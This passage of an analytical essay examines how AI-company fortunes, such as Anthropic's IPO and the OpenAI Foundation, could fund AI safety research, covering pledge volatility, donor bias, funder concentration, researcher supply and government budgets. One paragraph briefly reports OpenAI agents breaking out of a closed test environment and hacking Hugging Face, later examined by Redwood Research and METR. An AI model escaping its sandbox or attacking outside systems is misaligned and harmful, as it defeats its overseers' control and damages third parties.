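If the owners gave away 10 per cent of the $370 billion each year, they would add $37 billion to annual giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounds this to about $40 billion in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That would pay for four or five organisations the size of the Gates Foundation, but it is less than a tenth of American giving and would be spread across causes from malaria to animal welfare.

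The valuations have already changed. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At that price the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The company had also put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. That fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were together worth about another $136 billion. If OpenAI is kept at its May valuation, Ransohoff's method would now give about $47 billion a year.

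The 10 per cent rate is harder to defend. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out to Berger that wealthy people have tended to give away 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year, even during earlier drives to encourage giving. On $370 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich accepted roughly that figure but said some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades. He also said the estimate could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to delay giving.

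The founders' pledges are the least certain part. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will receive the money or when. The founders must wait up to a year before selling all their shares, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of theirs until spring 2027. Hardly any of this wealth can have paid for safety research in 2026.

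Nobody knows how much AI wealth will go to AI safety. If AI safety received 5 per cent of $40 billion a year, that would be $2 billion, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. But early commitments are going to many causes. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research on AI and jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 community groups. Berger notes that the United States cut its foreign aid by about $40 billion a year in 2025, so these donors could spend everything on replacing it.

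### What changes in the model

In the model of budgets and wages, independent money for worst-case research, E, stayed fixed while the mainstream budget, M, grew. Let φ be the percentage by which E grows when M grows by 1 per cent, and let a be the fraction of worst-case funding that comes from the mainstream. The number of worst-case researchers then rises if

a + (1 − a)φ > ε

where ε is the percentage rise in pay. If φ is zero, this is the old condition. If φ is 1, the left-hand side is 1, and the boom crowds in worst-case research at any spillover share, as long as some of the extra money goes to hiring and not just to higher pay. For a topic that gets nothing from the mainstream, a is zero, and donors only need to outpace wages. With ε between 0.2 and 0.3, the range that earlier studies of science funding suggest, they must give 2 or 3 per cent more for each 10 per cent that the mainstream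 grows.

In the earlier example with a spillover share of 0.1 per cent, the mainstream budget doubled, pay rose by a quarter and the number of worst-case researchers fell from 11 to 9.6. If donors' money also doubles, the number rises to 17.6, which is still about 1.1 per cent of the number of mainstream researchers. Donors would have to give only about 18 per cent more to keep the number at 11.

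Coefficient Giving's figures suggest that donor funding for AI safety has grown much faster than wages. If its sixfold increase over two years is typical of donors, their money would support fewer people only if the cost of employing a safety researcher, including compute, had risen more than sixfold. Pay at the top laboratories has risen a lot, but there is no sign of an increase that large across the field.

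### If share prices fall

The same link can reverse the gain. A slump increases the number of independent worst-case researchers only if E holds steady. In the example, halving the mainstream budget while E stays the same raises their number from 9.6 back to 11. If E halves too, their number falls from 17.6 to 11.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes a similar point, that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would shrink along with AI shares just as the case for that scrutiny grew stronger. It is doubtful that the case would grow stronger. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, there would be less danger to study. If they fell because of high interest rates or a price war, the danger could be as great as before, but the research would still lose its funding.

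On Anthropic's first day of trading, with the shares at roughly $95, the employees' pledges, the matching gifts and the Public Benefit Fund were worth an estimated $156 billion. Two trading days later the estimate was $144 billion. The loss was about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving calls the assets behind future giving "extremely volatile" and says the money may well never arrive.

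AI safety funding has already reversed once. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a fund that promised large grants for AI safety and similar causes, and people left their jobs to start new projects. FTX collapsed within months. The money disappeared, but many of the people it had attracted stayed, so more applicants competed for the remaining grants. Biomedical researchers who trained while the NIH budget doubled had a similar experience.

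Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares while prices are high and spending the proceeds steadily. A foundation with a diversified endowment could keep making grants through a crash. This approach would lower φ in good years as well as bad ones, and conflicts with the wish to spend quickly before AI becomes more dangerous.

### What AI-rich donors will pay for

Critics of this funding generally worry about unintended bias, not about donors trying to buy favourable results. People who work at the same company tend to share its view of the risks and hear about the same organisations, and they gain if the company does well. When each of them chooses freely what to fund, most may support evaluations and alignment methods that the company can use, and few may support groups that want it to stop building stronger models. Research groups that depend on these donors may also hesitate to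 publish something that would hurt them, even if nobody asks them not to. The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project had the same difficulty.

Anthropic's founders would keep an interest in the company even after giving away most of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder needs to keep only 2 per cent of the original stake to keep helping to decide how the founders' controlling vote is used. A founder could therefore be one of the largest donors to research on AI risk and still help run one of the companies that research examines.

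In the best-known case so far, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, and Berger says Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. So private donors had paid for expertise that helped outsiders examine OpenAI's most serious known failure. But the couple who were the largest donors behind this funding had also been early investors in OpenAI's main rival. Nobody has shown that the investment affected the findings, and the couple had already given up any personal profit from it.

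Some donors with AI wealth do fund efforts to restrict the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. His example shows that ownership doesn't dictate what a donor supports, but it isn't enough to predict what several thousand employees will do. Critics have suggested finding out by watching whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly over the next five years than the rest of the field.

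Concentrated funding is a problem even if every donor is impartial. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80 per cent of their budget from it. By then Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, groups linked to the rationalist movement (such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and many Republican-leaning think tanks. These may have been good decisions, but when one funder supplies most of the money, researchers may struggle to find other funding for a topic it drops. Solar geoengineering similarly had few funders while climate agencies avoided it.

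Berger replies that the new money will not all pass through his organisation. About half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own choices, and he expects the other donors to defer to existing funders well under half the time. He told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient Giving has begun to direct more money from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz. It has estimated that the grants it recommends to those donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as its own marginal grants, because outsiders can support things that Good Ventures can't or won't. This is a good answer to the worry about one funder's priorities, but it helps much less with a fall in share prices, because the fortunes of donors at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same industry.

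Private foundations struggle to fund advocacy because American law bars them from funding election campaigns and limits their support for lobbying. The Counterfactual, a newsletter about AI safety funding, argues that donors should put billions into media campaigns, lobbying and elections, because companies don't have to use alignment methods until a law requires it. It contrasts the $105 million the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the political arm of a leading safety group. Anthropic has since given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Some of the policies Anthropic backs would also protect its own business, including tighter controls on exporting advanced chips and a crackdown on rivals copying its models. Advocacy would not directly increase research on worst cases, but it would give donors a way to spend money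 without driving up researchers' pay.

### Whether there are enough people

The Counterfactual also doubts that the field could spend billions on research. The 2025 count of technical safety staff found about 600 full-time equivalents. Dividing $1 billion among them gives about $1.7 million each, or more than $800,000 each if the true number were twice as high. Much of the money pays for compute, training and other expenses, but sums like these suggest that money is no longer the scarce input.

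Part of that scarcity is a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough grantmakers the money often sits unspent for another year. Three investigators on its technical safety team handled about $140 million in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. The team thought the value per dollar had stayed about the same as its grantmaking grew, though it was judging its own grants. If so, it had been turning down or missing good projects for lack of time.

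One reader of the post doubted the shortage and named five established safety organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other donors so that it doesn't rely on one, because its next project is useful but not useful enough, or because it is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. The exchange suggests that the funder's standards are part of the bottleneck. A funder that accepted more ordinary projects could spend faster, and a smaller fund sped up its spending by hiring people for a month or two to choose its grants.

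Coefficient Giving has also changed its methods, and now makes larger grants with fewer approvals and looks for people to start new organisations. It has told grantees to plan for higher salaries and bigger compute budgets. Some of its recent grants are likely to bring new people into the field. For example, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, will add to the field only as far as Resolution hires people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

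In the model, mainstream employers set the pay, w. But if donors' money grows faster than the supply of experienced researchers, donors also drive up w. If that supply is fixed, a larger E pays the same people more. The Counterfactual proposes that donors offer $500,000 to $1 million a year to draw researchers away from capability work. At $750,000 each, $1 billion would pay for about 1,300 people for a year, more than doubling the 2025 count. Such pay would also make existing safety staff more expensive, so the net gain in researchers would be smaller. But unlike most hiring in a boom, these offers would take people from the work that many donors think creates the danger.

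Training people takes longer but costs less. The field already has plenty of beginners but lacks supervisors and people to run organisations. A new residency trains operations staff, recruiters and fundraisers, though its first group has at most 30 places. Steady funding would suit this kind of training best, and funding that depends on share prices is unlikely to be steady.

### Government money

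Public budgets don't depend on the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, and officials have no shares to protect. Governments could also spend far more than any donor, but the AI safety research programmes they have announced have been small beside the new private money. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. ARIA, the agency that funds the tipping-points programme, set aside £59 million for research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In 2025 the AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the backers, so that money was not wholly separate from the industry.

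Those three sums total about $230 million over several years, and later budgets may be larger. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio. Canada and Germany's commitment of more than $200 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is closer in size to the largest private grants.

Public money carries a different risk, because a new government can change priorities, as the attempt to break up NCAR and NIAID's retreat from biodefence show. A field funded by both governments and AI fortunes would be more secure than one that relied on either alone, since it is unlikely to lose one to an election and the other to a stock market crash at the same time.

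Berger also told Smith that the American and British AI safety institutes had found it hard to retain staff, and argued that philanthropy can develop experts whom regulators later hire. Some people are now moving in the other direction. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute.
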